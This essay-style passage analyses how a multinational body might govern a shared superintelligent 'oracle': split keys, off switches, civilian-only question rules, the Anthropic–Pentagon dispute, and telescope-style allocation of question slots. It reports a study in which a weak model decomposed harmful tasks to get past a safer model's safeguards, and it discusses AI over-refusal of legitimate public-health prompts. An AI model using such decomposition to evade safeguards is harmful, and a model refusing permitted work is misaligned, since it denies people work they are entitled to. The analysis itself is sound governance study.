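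In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in this way. For nine founders, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. With only five, every possible key remains equally likely, provided the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock. The host would need five other founders to unlock the weights, and any six of the other eight could unlock them without the host.

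If a shared body had held Mythos 5 in June 2026 with all three safeguards in place, the off switches would have been useless at first, because the order had already stopped the system. They would have become useful on 26 June, when selected Americans regained access but allies did not. The other founders could then have threatened to shut the system down for everyone. The divided key would not have helped much, because the weights were already unlocked and the US government was not trying to copy them.

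The second site would have mattered most, because the other members could have kept asking questions there if it had held a complete, running copy. In the example body, with capacity split equally between the sites, they would have had 500 of the usual 1,000 question slots a year. But the second site would have needed to be independent of any American operator, since a US company would probably have obeyed the order at its foreign data centres too. The order also required a licence to transfer the models from one foreign country to another.

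US law can also restrict a foreign site's supply of chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested Singapore as a neutral home for their exclusive AI laboratory, but an international laboratory there would now probably need American permission for new chips. A second site should therefore have several years' worth of spare chips before the body depends on it. The spares would give members time to negotiate, though newer systems could still overtake the site's own.

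Off switches create a risk of wrongful shutdown. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of shutting the system down by mistake, because of a hacked control, or out of anger at another member. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The body could reduce the damage by letting one founder stop the system for two days but requiring three to keep it off longer.

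### If the host seizes the site

A host that sent troops into the data centre would probably cut the centre's outside connections first, to block the other founders' shutdown signals. The machines should therefore stop by default. They could require fresh permission from several founders every few hours and lock the weights if it didn't arrive. The host might still copy the weights from the running machines before the permission expired, or break the locks later, since it would have the hardware and plenty of time.

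Immunities would be of little use by then. In the 1990s the United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation called KEDO to build nuclear reactors in North Korea, and North Korea agreed to protect KEDO's property. When KEDO abandoned the half-built reactors in 2006, North Korea refused to let it remove its vehicles and construction equipment. KEDO demanded compensation but could not enforce the claim. An oracle body would have more leverage over its host if its other members supplied something the host needed, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips.

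If the locks held, the host would gain many chips but not the oracle, and the other founders could continue at their own sites. If the locks failed, the host would have the oracle too. If the host were the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity, it could run many more copies than everyone else combined. The other founders would still have their own superintelligent system at the second site, but they might have little time to use it before the host pulled ahead.

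## Defining which questions are allowed

Members of an oracle body would still need to agree on what they may ask, even if no host could seize the machines. Many founders would probably start with a civilian-only rule, a charter clause that forbids questions asked for military purposes. Its main difficulty is dual use, since the same answer can have both civilian and military applications. Members will trust such a rule only if honest reviewers from different countries would usually make the same decision about the same request.

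### Four tests applied to six questions

Reviewers could judge a request by who is asking, what it is about, what use the requester declares, or what effect the answer would probably have. Suppose they receive six requests:

- A car research institute wants a design for a rechargeable battery that stores 500 watt-hours per kilogram, for electric cars.
- An army medical service wants a plague vaccine, to protect soldiers and nearby civilians.
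- A cybersecurity agency wants a list of unknown flaws in a widely used operating system, so that hospitals can repair them.
- An agriculture ministry wants a forecast of a rival country's wheat harvest, to plan its own imports.
- A civil space agency wants the exact orbit of every satellite for the next month, to avoid collisions.
- A trade ministry wants the best bargaining strategy against a neighbour, to prepare for talks.

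The table assumes that the "who asks" test excludes armed forces and intelligence services. The subject test uses a list that bans questions about high-energy batteries, undisclosed software flaws and the orbits of military satellites. The effect test excludes answers likely to do more military harm than civilian good.

| Request | Who asks | Subject | Declared use | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
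| Battery | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: it would also help drones and submarines |
| Vaccine | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: soldiers and civilians both benefit | Allow |
| Software flaws | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: someone might attack before the repair |
| Rival's harvest | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unclear: it would show when a blockade would hurt most |
| Satellite orbits | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: it would show when spy satellites are overhead |
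| Bargaining strategy | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow: the harm isn't military |

Only the bargaining request passes all four tests, though the neighbour would object to it more than to most of the others. A civilian-only rule does not prevent economic harm, so members who want protection from each other's trade ministries need a separate clause.

Reviewers could easily agree on who is asking a question, but an army could get a university to ask on its behalf. Governments also draw the line between civilian and military differently. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, while its American counterpart belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. If only civilian bodies were allowed to ask, the American agency could ask a question about hospital computers that the British one could not.

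The declared use is just as easy to agree on, because both reviewers read the same sentence, but a requester can lie about it. The likely effect is what members care about, but judging it requires a prediction, and a reviewer whose country fears a blockade will predict a different effect from one whose country doesn't.

Founders could measure how well reviewers agree before they sign anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this, compares the observed rate of agreement, pₒ, with the rate expected by chance, pₑ:

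κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two reviewers each allow 90% of requests and agree on 85% of them. Two people who allowed 90% at random would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Founders could give a few hundred sample requests to pairs of reviewers from rival countries and rewrite the rule if κ were this low.

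### How peaceful-purpose clauses have worked

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The military clause has caused little trouble, partly because particle physics has few direct military uses and partly because publication prevents any member from gaining a secret advantage. The clause limits CERN's own work but not what others do with it. Armed forces use the World Wide Web, for example, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN. An oracle body would have to keep some answers secret, so it couldn't rely on publication in the same way.

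The meaning of a clause can change while its wording stays the same, as it has at the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA's 1975 convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Some lawyers take "peaceful" to mean non-military, and others non-aggressive, which allows defence. An ESA position paper concluded in 2003 that the convention did not rule out work on security and defence. In November 2025 member states funded European Resilience from Space, a programme of satellite imaging, navigation and communications for defence as well as civilian users. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave them understandable reasons to do so, and they didn't need to amend the convention. If an oracle body's charter left "peaceful" undefined, its strongest member could push for a similar reinterpretation. The charter should therefore require the same majority for reinterpreting the word as for amending it.

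The statute of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, requires the agency to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". Inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty aim only to stop countries without nuclear weapons from diverting material to nuclear explosives. A country can even withdraw uranium from normal inspection to fuel a submarine. The narrower rule permits more, but inspectors can check compliance by measuring material, without deciding what counts as military.

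India's 1974 nuclear test shows how a rule about purposes can fail. Canada had supplied a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor to set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had tried using nuclear explosions to dig craters and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty included a promise to share the benefits of such explosions. But Canada had warned India beforehand that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. Raja Ramanna, who helped lead the project, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

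After the test, supplier countries stopped relying on the word "peaceful". From 1978 the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, required buyers to promise not to make any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. If the civilian and military versions of something are physically the same, drafters should ban the thing itself. Under such a rule, an oracle would be barred from giving a method for making a virus spread more easily between people, even to a vaccine researcher.

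Export-control lists go further by setting numerical thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers rechargeable cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram. Two engineers who tested the same cell would almost certainly agree on whether it was covered. However, ordinary products eventually pass such thresholds, and members update the list by consensus, so one government can keep an outdated entry in place. Lists can also be badly worded. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls related to "intrusion software", and security researchers complained that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a colleague abroad. The members added exemptions in 2017.

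The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but only in types and quantities that fit those purposes, which gives inspectors something to measure. An oracle body could similarly require that the level of detail in a request fit its declared use. An agriculture ministry planning its imports needs to know the size of a rival country's harvest, but not when each of that country's grain stores will be empty. This requirement wouldn't catch every lie, but it would let reviewers check a declared use against the question itself.

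### Why judging single questions isn't enough

Even a consistent rule would fail if reviewers judged each question separately, because a requester can often split a forbidden question into several that look harmless. Suppose the charter bans bargaining advice against another member. A trade ministry could ask about a neighbouring member's next harvest, its need for foreign currency, the industries its governing party depends on, and the concessions it made in earlier talks. Each question looks like ordinary economics, but a competent official could combine the answers into a bargaining strategy. Two allies could also split the questions between them.

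If a plan needed ten answers and reviewers had an independent 5% chance of refusing each question, all ten would get through about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The requester could then reword any refused questions. In a 2024 study, the computer scientists Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt had a weak AI model with few safeguards split up harmful tasks and send the harmless-looking parts to a stronger, safer model. On one set of programming tasks, the two models together produced code with security holes 43% of the time, while neither managed more than 3% alone.

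US secrecy rules already address this problem by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. Reviewers in an oracle body would likewise need to see a member's earlier requests, ask what project a new request belongs to, and look for matching requests from the member's allies. They could also use a few question slots to ask the oracle what someone could work out from all the answers a member has received.

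This kind of review would make the reviewers valuable to spies, because they would hold a complete file of each member's requests. The reviewers also couldn't account for what a member knew from other sources. The strongest member might need two answers where a small state needed ten, so it would be the hardest to catch.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US military to a very short list of forbidden uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using national security versions of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. By January 2026 the terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual,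 as Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal label followed in early March. According to Chatham House, no US company had received that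 label before.

The Pentagon had a serious argument, because commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, points to the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations for the Pentagon, objected in particular to a suggestion that the military could call Anthropic in real time to request an exception, which he said would give the company "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An oracle body that reviewed urgent military questions one by one would face the same objection.

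The courts reached different conclusions under two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the label was illegal under a 2010 law and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found no evidence that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate label under a 2018 law, finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing certain tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic shaped each new version through training and that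 the military would eventually need those versions. The dissenting judge thought the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a directive about AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The directive doesn't explicitly mention contractual limits on use, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's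 National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets it as covering companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

An oracle body that screened questions would have the power that this directive denies to suppliers. The directive covers only companies and adversaries, so it might not apply to a treaty body. But a government with this policy would be unlikely to rely on a screened oracle for military work. It might still accept a civilian-only rule if it had a comparable system of its own for military questions. The rule would then mostly restrict weaker members, which would have no such system.

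The case is only a partial guide, because Anthropic was one company setting terms for its own government. States that signed a charter would have written the limits themselves, which would weaken the complaint that outsiders were dictating to their armed forces. An oracle might also be harder to replace. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that federal agencies began testing Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. Members' dependence on the oracle could help a body defend its rules, but it would also give a strong member more reason to break them. The charter should avoid "lawful" as its standard, since each member would apply its own law.

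### A banned list, a permitted list or precedents

A short list of banned subjects is predictable and easy to explain to the public. But it leaves everything else open, including dangers that nobody foresaw, which is a serious weakness with a system that may discover new ones. A list of permitted subjects keeps out unexpected dangers, but it also excludes useful questions that the drafters didn't think of, and a host that disliked a new subject could delay adding it.

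Reviewers could instead decide each case and publish their reasons, as judges do. Members could then predict later decisions and point out inconsistent ones. Publishing a refused question in full might reveal a member's plans or what made the question dangerous, so reviewers would sometimes have to publish a summary without the requester's name. The early cases would matter most because they would set precedents for everyone. A host with a large legal staff could shape those precedents by submitting many well-prepared requests in the first year.

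A combination of a banned list, a permitted list and a panel would probably work best. The charter could ban a few subjects, such as weapons capable of mass killing and attacks on members' hospitals and power stations, regardless of who asks or why. The body could quickly approve most requests using a permitted list of subjects, such as crop diseases and pure mathematics, after checking for split questions. A panel would decide the rest and publish its reasons. If 600 of the example body's 1,000 requests a year were on the permitted list and 20 were on the banned one, the panel would decide the other 380, about three every two working days.

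The panel would also need a rule for military bodies that ask protective questions. Refusing the plague vaccine because soldiers would receive it seems bad, and so does letting one army keep the vaccine to itself. The charter could allow them to ask these questions on condition that every member gets the answer.

### The cost of refusing too much

Anthropic's dealings with the US government also include a small example of excessive caution. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A wrongful refusal by an oracle body could last much longer, because the requester would have no other version to use.

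Such mistakes could easily outnumber correct refusals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of those while wrongly refusing 5% of the harmless ones. They would refuse 18 dangerous requests and 49 harmless ones, so about 73% of refusals would be wrong. If stricter reviewers caught 19 of the dangerous requests but wrongly refused 15% of the harmless ones, they would stop one more dangerous question by refusing 98 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous question was about a pandemic virus but not if it was about a harvest, so the panel should be much stricter on some subjects than on others.

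Reviewers will tend to be too strict about every kind of question unless the charter gives them a reason not to be. They will be blamed if they approve a question that leads to an attack, but are unlikely to be blamed for refusing a medical question that could have saved lives, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Members that get too many refusals may also hide their real purposes or fund a rival system. Auditors should therefore examine a random sample of refusals as well as approvals, and requesters should get written reasons and be able to appeal to different reviewers.

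## Dividing a limited number of questions among members

A question that passes review still needs one of the example body's 1,000 slots a year. Astronomers have rationed telescope time in a similar way for decades and have published unusually good data on the results. Before copying their methods, drafters should work out which resources an oracle body would run short of.

### What would be scarce

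Computing power is the obvious limit on the number of questions, and it was part of the White House's objection to wider access to Mythos in 2026. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $10,000 today would cost about $60 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites faster falls for some levels of performance.

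These figures describe the cost of matching an old result, but members would want answers from the newest system. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, also notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Computing power could therefore stay scarce for the hardest questions.

It is harder to add people to review questions and check answers. Suppose the example body has 20 specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 32,000 hours in total. If reviewing a request takes four hours and checking an answer takes 24, they can review 2,000 requests and check 1,000 answers a year. With 4,400 requests, reviewing would take 17,600 hours and leave time to check only 600 answers. Some answers need much less work, such as formal proofs that a computer can check, but a medical answer could take far more than 24 hours. Under these assumptions, a large increase in requests reduces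 the number of answers the body can check, even if computing is free.

### How astronomers award telescope time

An allocation committee is a panel that ranks requests for a scarce shared instrument and awards time on it. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs one for the Hubble telescope and one for the James Webb telescope. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, describe how Webb's committee awarded the year of observing that began in July 2026:

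1. *Call.* STScI published the rules on 1 August 2025 and set a deadline of 15 October.
2. *Proposals.* Astronomers sent in 2,930. STScI disqualified 75, for example for revealing who the applicants were. The rest asked for almost 100,000 hours, about 12 times what Webb could offer.
3. *Panel ranking.* About 550 people took part in the review. Those who judged the smallest requests worked separately and never met. Other panels gave preliminary grades, met to discuss the top 30–35%, and ranked those again, taking account of overlaps and the balance between subjects.
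4. *Award.* STScI's director received the recommendations in March 2026 and announced 254 successful proposals, or 8.9%.
5. *Technical check.* Staff then confirmed that the telescope could make each observation and that nobody had already made it.

The director can also award up to 10% of the time without the committee. In 1995 Robert Williams, then the director, used this reserve to point Hubble at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, and the image showed about 3,000 galaxies. A current programme, Rocky Worlds, uses the reserve to look for atmospheres on rocky planets around other stars. In December 2025, Webb's user committee heard about changes to the policy on such programmes (Cowing, 2026, *JWST Users Committee Meeting*).

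Competition for time on the Webb telescope is increasing. In 2024, applicants asked for about nine times the available hours. In autumn 2026, they asked for 138,460 hours, 18 times the 7,700 available, according to STScI's *JWST Observer News*. STScI reports that applicants for Hubble, which is 36 years old, asked for about 7.5 times the available hours in 2026.

Webb's way of dividing hours among its panels would be risky to copy. Each panel starts with hours in proportion to the time that applicants in its subject requested, so a subject that attracts more requests gets more telescope time. That makes sense if requests reflect where the interesting science is. But in an oracle body with subject panels, a host that wanted more questions about semiconductors and fewer about crops could get them by submitting more requests about semiconductors.

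### What hiding applicants' names changed

Reviewers who know who is asking may favour people they know or institutions they admire. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, compared men's and women's success rates on Hubble over eleven rounds. Men did better in every round. The gap in any single round could have been chance, but if neither sex had an advantage, men would do better in all eleven only about once in 2,000 times. The gap was smaller among applicants who had finished their doctorates since 2000. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) gives the overall success rates as 23% for men and 19% for women.

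In 2018 STScI began hiding applicants' names from Hubble's reviewers, as well as reviewers' names from applicants. In the first round under this system, 8.7% of women's proposals succeeded, compared with 8.0% of men's. It was the first time in 18 years that women had done better. NASA decided to hide names at all its facilities. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) describes the gap between men's and women's success rates as effectively removed.

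That is too strong, because Hubble accepted only about 40 proposals in that round, and one fewer award to a woman would have erased women's lead. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men were ahead again in the next three rounds, and that early-career scientists' success rate rose from about 5% to 30%. Since 30% is higher than even the men's rate before the change, it may be early-career scientists' share of the awards rather than their success rate.

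ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile that Europe, North America and East Asia run with Chile, also hid applicants' names. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022) found no significant difference in recent rounds between the rankings of men's and women's proposals, before or after names were hidden. Regional gaps persisted, with European and North American proposals ranking above average and Chilean and East Asian ones below. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026), which covered a longer period, found that East Asian proposals had improved and that the most experienced applicants had lost much of their advantage.

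When reviewers couldn't see names, Chilean astronomers' lower scores were more likely due to less fluent English and fewer experienced colleagues to help with drafts than to prejudice. A small member of an oracle body would have the same disadvantages. Hiding names would protect it from prejudice, but it would still have to compete with a host that had a hundred skilled proposal writers.

A related weakness of merit ranking is that it can favor subjects that are already well studied. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, give the example of research on AI news systems. A study of English-language systems can start with data and early results, so a panel will reasonably call it more feasible than a study of systems in a language with few speakers. If panels keep choosing on that basis, the smaller language will stay poorly studied. In the same way,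 a country with few health records could lose a competition for question slots even if its epidemic was worse.

### Letting applicants review each other

As proposals multiplied, observatories struggled to find enough reviewers. By 2019 the ALMA observatory needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, and a typical panel had to read about 100 proposals. Since 2021 its applicants have done most of the reviewing. Each team names one member, who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst. If that person doesn't submit the rankings, ALMA can disqualify the team's own proposal. ALMA discards the worst of the ten ranks each proposal receives and averages the others.

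The European Southern Observatory (ESO) uses a similar system for small requests (ESO, *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*). In the round that closed in September 2025, applicants reviewed 70% of the proposals, but these accounted for only 24% of the requested time. Expert panels judged the rest (ESO, 2025).

Carpenter and Corvillón compared review by applicants with review by panels, using more than 20,000 proposals to ALMA. The two methods produced similar patterns by region, sex and scientific field. ALMA introduced applicant review and full anonymity at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

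Individual reviewers disagreed widely. About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different applicants, compared with about 41% if everyone had ranked at random (1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰). Before they met, panel members disagreed about as much as the applicants did. After they had talked, their disagreement was only 9.1% smaller than the applicants', according to ALMA's summary of the study.

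The ranks that a proposal received typically varied by about 2.6 places. Averaging ten ranks reduces the uncertainty to about 0.8 of a place (2.6/√10). ALMA can therefore tell strong proposals from weak ones, but the order of proposals near the cut-off is partly luck.

Applicant review makes it laborious to flood the system with requests, an advantage that an oracle body would badly need. At ESO, someone who submits two proposals may have to review twenty. Rich members could do this work more easily than poor ones, but the number of reviewers would at least grow with the number of requests.

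Rivalry is a bigger problem. ESO's reviewers can decline to judge a direct competitor, but in a nine-member body almost every reviewer might work for a competitor. Discarding the worst rank would neutralise one hostile reviewer but not two who cooperated. ESO argues that applicant review doesn't increase the risk of plagiarism, because each reviewer sees about ten proposals while a panel member sees about eighty. That wouldn't reassure a defence ministry if one of the ten reviewers worked for the country the ministry was asking about. Applicant review therefore suits questions about crop diseases much better than questions with military or commercial value.

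### AI-written proposals

The Webb telescope received 2,377 proposals in 2024 (STScI, *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*, 2024) and 3,639 in 2026, an increase of 53%. AI probably contributed, since it makes proposals much quicker to write, but nobody has shown how much. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026), a post by the journal editor who blogs as telescoper, discusses an estimate that more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with AI help, although very few declare it. The estimate is based on how much more often certain words now appear, so it depends on assumptions about how often astronomers would have used them without AI.

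A rise in the number of proposals per call can also be misleading. ESO received about 40% more proposals in 2025 than in earlier rounds, but its *Call for Proposals for Period 117* (2025) announced a change from two calls a year to one. If the two earlier calls had each drawn 100 proposals, the new one would have drawn 140, which is 30% fewer than the earlier yearly total of 200.

Observatories and funders are responding in several ways:

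- Webb's applicants must declare their use of AI. STScI disqualifies all the proposals involved if an applicant submits near-copies, and it doesn't accept invented references. According to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, the people who submitted the most proposals in 2025 won nothing.
- Webb's 2026 applicants may have to review proposals in the next round or nominate a colleague, STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* warns. STScI also moved many small requests to reviewers who don't meet.
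- In a British call for cybersecurity research, AI alone rejected half of the applications before any person had read them, which Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports caused concern among academics.
- Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, explored having language models compare proposals in pairs. Comparing every pair among 1,000 requests takes 499,500 comparisons, which is impractical for people but easy for a machine.

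AI could also make an oracle body fairer by helping a ministry with two English speakers write requests as fluently as the host. But it would make good writing almost useless as evidence of a good question. AI screening would save reviewers' time, but a member with access to the screening model could run thousands of drafts through it until one scored well. The oracle shouldn't rank the requests, because it would then influence what people asked it.

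### National shares

The ALMA telescope in Chile divides observing time by regional share as well as merit. Europe and North America each get 33.75% of the time, East Asia gets 22.5%, and Chile gets 10% as the host. Reviewers rank the proposals, and ALMA then fills the schedule with these shares in mind, so a proposal can get time even when a higher-ranked one doesn't.

The shares greatly affect astronomers' chances of getting time. For 2026–27, ALMA's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) gives the ratio of hours requested to hours offered as 10.2 for Europe and 5.2 for Chile, so an hour requested by Chile was, on average, about twice as likely to be granted. If ALMA had divided its 4,300 hours in proportion to requests, Chile would have received about 256 hours instead of 430. As a result, European astronomers lose some good proposals, but guaranteed time is one reason countries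 agree to build or host a telescope.

The Webb telescope uses minimum shares instead. The European and Canadian space agencies helped to build it and expect at least 15% and 5% of the time. In the round that Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz describe, they won 26.5% and 5.6% of the hours, so the minimums took no time away from other applicants. A minimum share displaces better proposals only when a partner would otherwise fall below it, whereas a fixed share can do so every year.

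Some supercomputer time is divided by mixed systems. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, awards up to 60% of the time on the department's leading research computers by open competition, which foreigners can enter. The department keeps most of the rest for work close to its missions and for a director's reserve. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for the European Union and its partners, pays about half the cost of the largest machines and controls a matching share of their time. It awards much of its share by competition, and the host country and its partners divide the time that EuroHPC doesn't control. An oracle body could copy this split, but it would also need to consider whether one member's answers could harm another, which is rarely a concern for supercomputer centres.

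### Lotteries, prices and urgency

Reviewers can't reliably rank questions of similar merit, so a lottery among those near the cut-off would lower the quality of the chosen questions only slightly. The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots among grant applications near its cut-off since 2021, and the British Academy awards small grants by lottery among all applicants who meet its standard. Powerful members also can't sway a random draw by lobbying. But entering often improves the chance of winning, so a lottery works only if the rules limit entries.

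Selling slots would raise money and discourage trivial questions, but the richest members would buy most of the slots. A body could avoid this by giving members an artificial currency to bid with. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, has done this since 2005. It gives each food bank tokens according to need, and the food banks use them to bid for truckloads of donated food. An oracle body could give every member the same number of tokens. A small state could then save its tokens for a year and outbid the host on the question it cared about most. However, anyone who saw the bids would learn what the state was worried about.

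Some questions can't wait for an annual competition. In March 2020 US agencies, companies and universities set up a consortium that gave free supercomputer time to COVID-19 research, with reviewers judging proposals as they arrived. But if there is no penalty for claiming urgency, every ministry will call its question urgent. A body could deduct two ordinary slots for each urgent question and return one if reviewers later agreed that the emergency was real.

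### Dividing the example body's 1,000 slots

Suppose the charter awards 500 slots by merit and 300 in proportion to votes, and keeps 100 for non-members and 100 in reserve. Members submit 2,000 requests of equal average quality. The host submits 1,200 of them, or 60%, and the other eight submit 100 each. If the host has a share s of the requests and a share v of the votes, it can expect

500s + 300v = 500 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52 = 300 + 156 = 456 slots.

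That is 57% of the 800 slots open to members, more than its 52% share of the votes. Each of the other members gets 43 slots. The table shows the results under different rules or different behaviour by the host.

| Change | Host's slots | Each other member's slots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 456 | 43 |
| A lottery replaces merit, with one ticket per request | 456 | 43 |
| An auction replaces merit, and the host does 70% of the spending | 506 | 37 |
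| The host's requests are 50% more likely to succeed | 502 | 37 |
| The host triples its requests to 3,600 | 565 | 29 |
| The host gets the whole reserve | 556 | 43 |
| Members share the 300 quota slots equally | 333 | 58 |
| The host may submit only 200 requests | 256 | 68 |
| Equal quotas and a limit of 200 requests | 133 | 83 |

Limiting the host's requests does more than dividing the quota equally, and a simple lottery does nothing. The limit would need to cover everyone in the host country, including universities and companies; otherwise the host could avoid it by asking them to apply. The host could also persuade an ally to submit requests on its behalf. It might accept the limit more readily if it kept its 156 quota slots, because it could still tell voters it had the largest guaranteed share.

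If the body had only the 20 specialists described earlier, tripling requests would also leave them less time to check answers. With 4,400 requests to review, they could check just 600 answers, so everyone's slots would shrink by 40%. The host would get about 339, fewer than it started with, and each other member about 18. A host that relied on the oracle would therefore hurt itself by submitting so many requests. But a host with a comparable system of its own might not mind losing 117 answers if its rivals lost more than half of theirs.

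The reserve needs its own safeguards. Astronomers let a director award telescope time without anyone else's approval because a bad choice only wastes some observing time, but an oracle body's director might owe the job to the host. The charter could restrict the reserve to emergencies and limit each member to 20 of its slots a year. The host could then raise its total from 456 to at most 476.

### Where telescopes stop being a useful model

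Astronomers compete for telescope time, but they mostly share the goal of understanding the universe, and they publish their results. Of the hours awarded on the Webb telescope in March 2026, 28% will produce data that anyone can use immediately, and most of the rest will produce data that becomes public within a year. An astronomer who loses the competition can therefore often still use the winner's data, but a state that loses a question slot to a rival may get nothing, or the rival may use the answer against it.

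States also lack a common idea of merit. ALMA's reviewers shared a goal, yet they often disagreed completely about a proposal. Reviewers from nine governments would have to compare a cure for a wheat disease with a forecast of one country's banking system, and each could sincerely rank their own country's problem first. Merit ranking would work best among questions of the same kind, such as medical ones.

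A question also reveals what the asker is planning. If a finance ministry asked how long its banks could survive a panic, a leak of the question could start one. Astronomers also worry about rivals stealing their ideas, but losing a discovery is less serious than a currency collapse. Merit competition increases the risk of exposure, because applicants have to explain why their questions matter, and the explanation may reveal more than the question.

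Members could use the merit competition for questions whose answers they are willing to share, and their quotas for private ones. Only a small panel would need to read the private questions before admitting them. Each member's quota would then limit how many private questions it could ask. Under the original rules, the host could ask 156 a year and each other member only 18. Equal quotas would give every member 33, so they are much more valuable than they appear in the table.

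The timing of questions can also reveal a member's plans. A member that suddenly used five urgent slots in a week would alert the others even if they never saw the questions. The body could hide some of this timing by submitting ordinary questions in monthly batches and reporting only annual totals.

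## Deciding who sees the answers

Before the oracle answers a question, the body should decide who will read the answer, because nobody can make a reader forget it. The main choices are to publish everything, tell all members, tell only the asker, publish after a delay, or publish the question and hold back the answer.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every answer | Anyone can check the answer, and no member gains a private lead | Attackers read it too |
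| Tell all members | No member can surprise the others | One leak ends the secrecy, and non-members get nothing |
| Tell only the asker | Members can safely ask about their own weaknesses | Members can use answers against each other |
| Publish after a delay | There is time to repair flaws and look for dangers | Early readers get a head start |
| Publish only the question | Outsiders can see how members use the oracle | It reveals what the asker fears and where others should look |

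### Why an asker prefers secrecy

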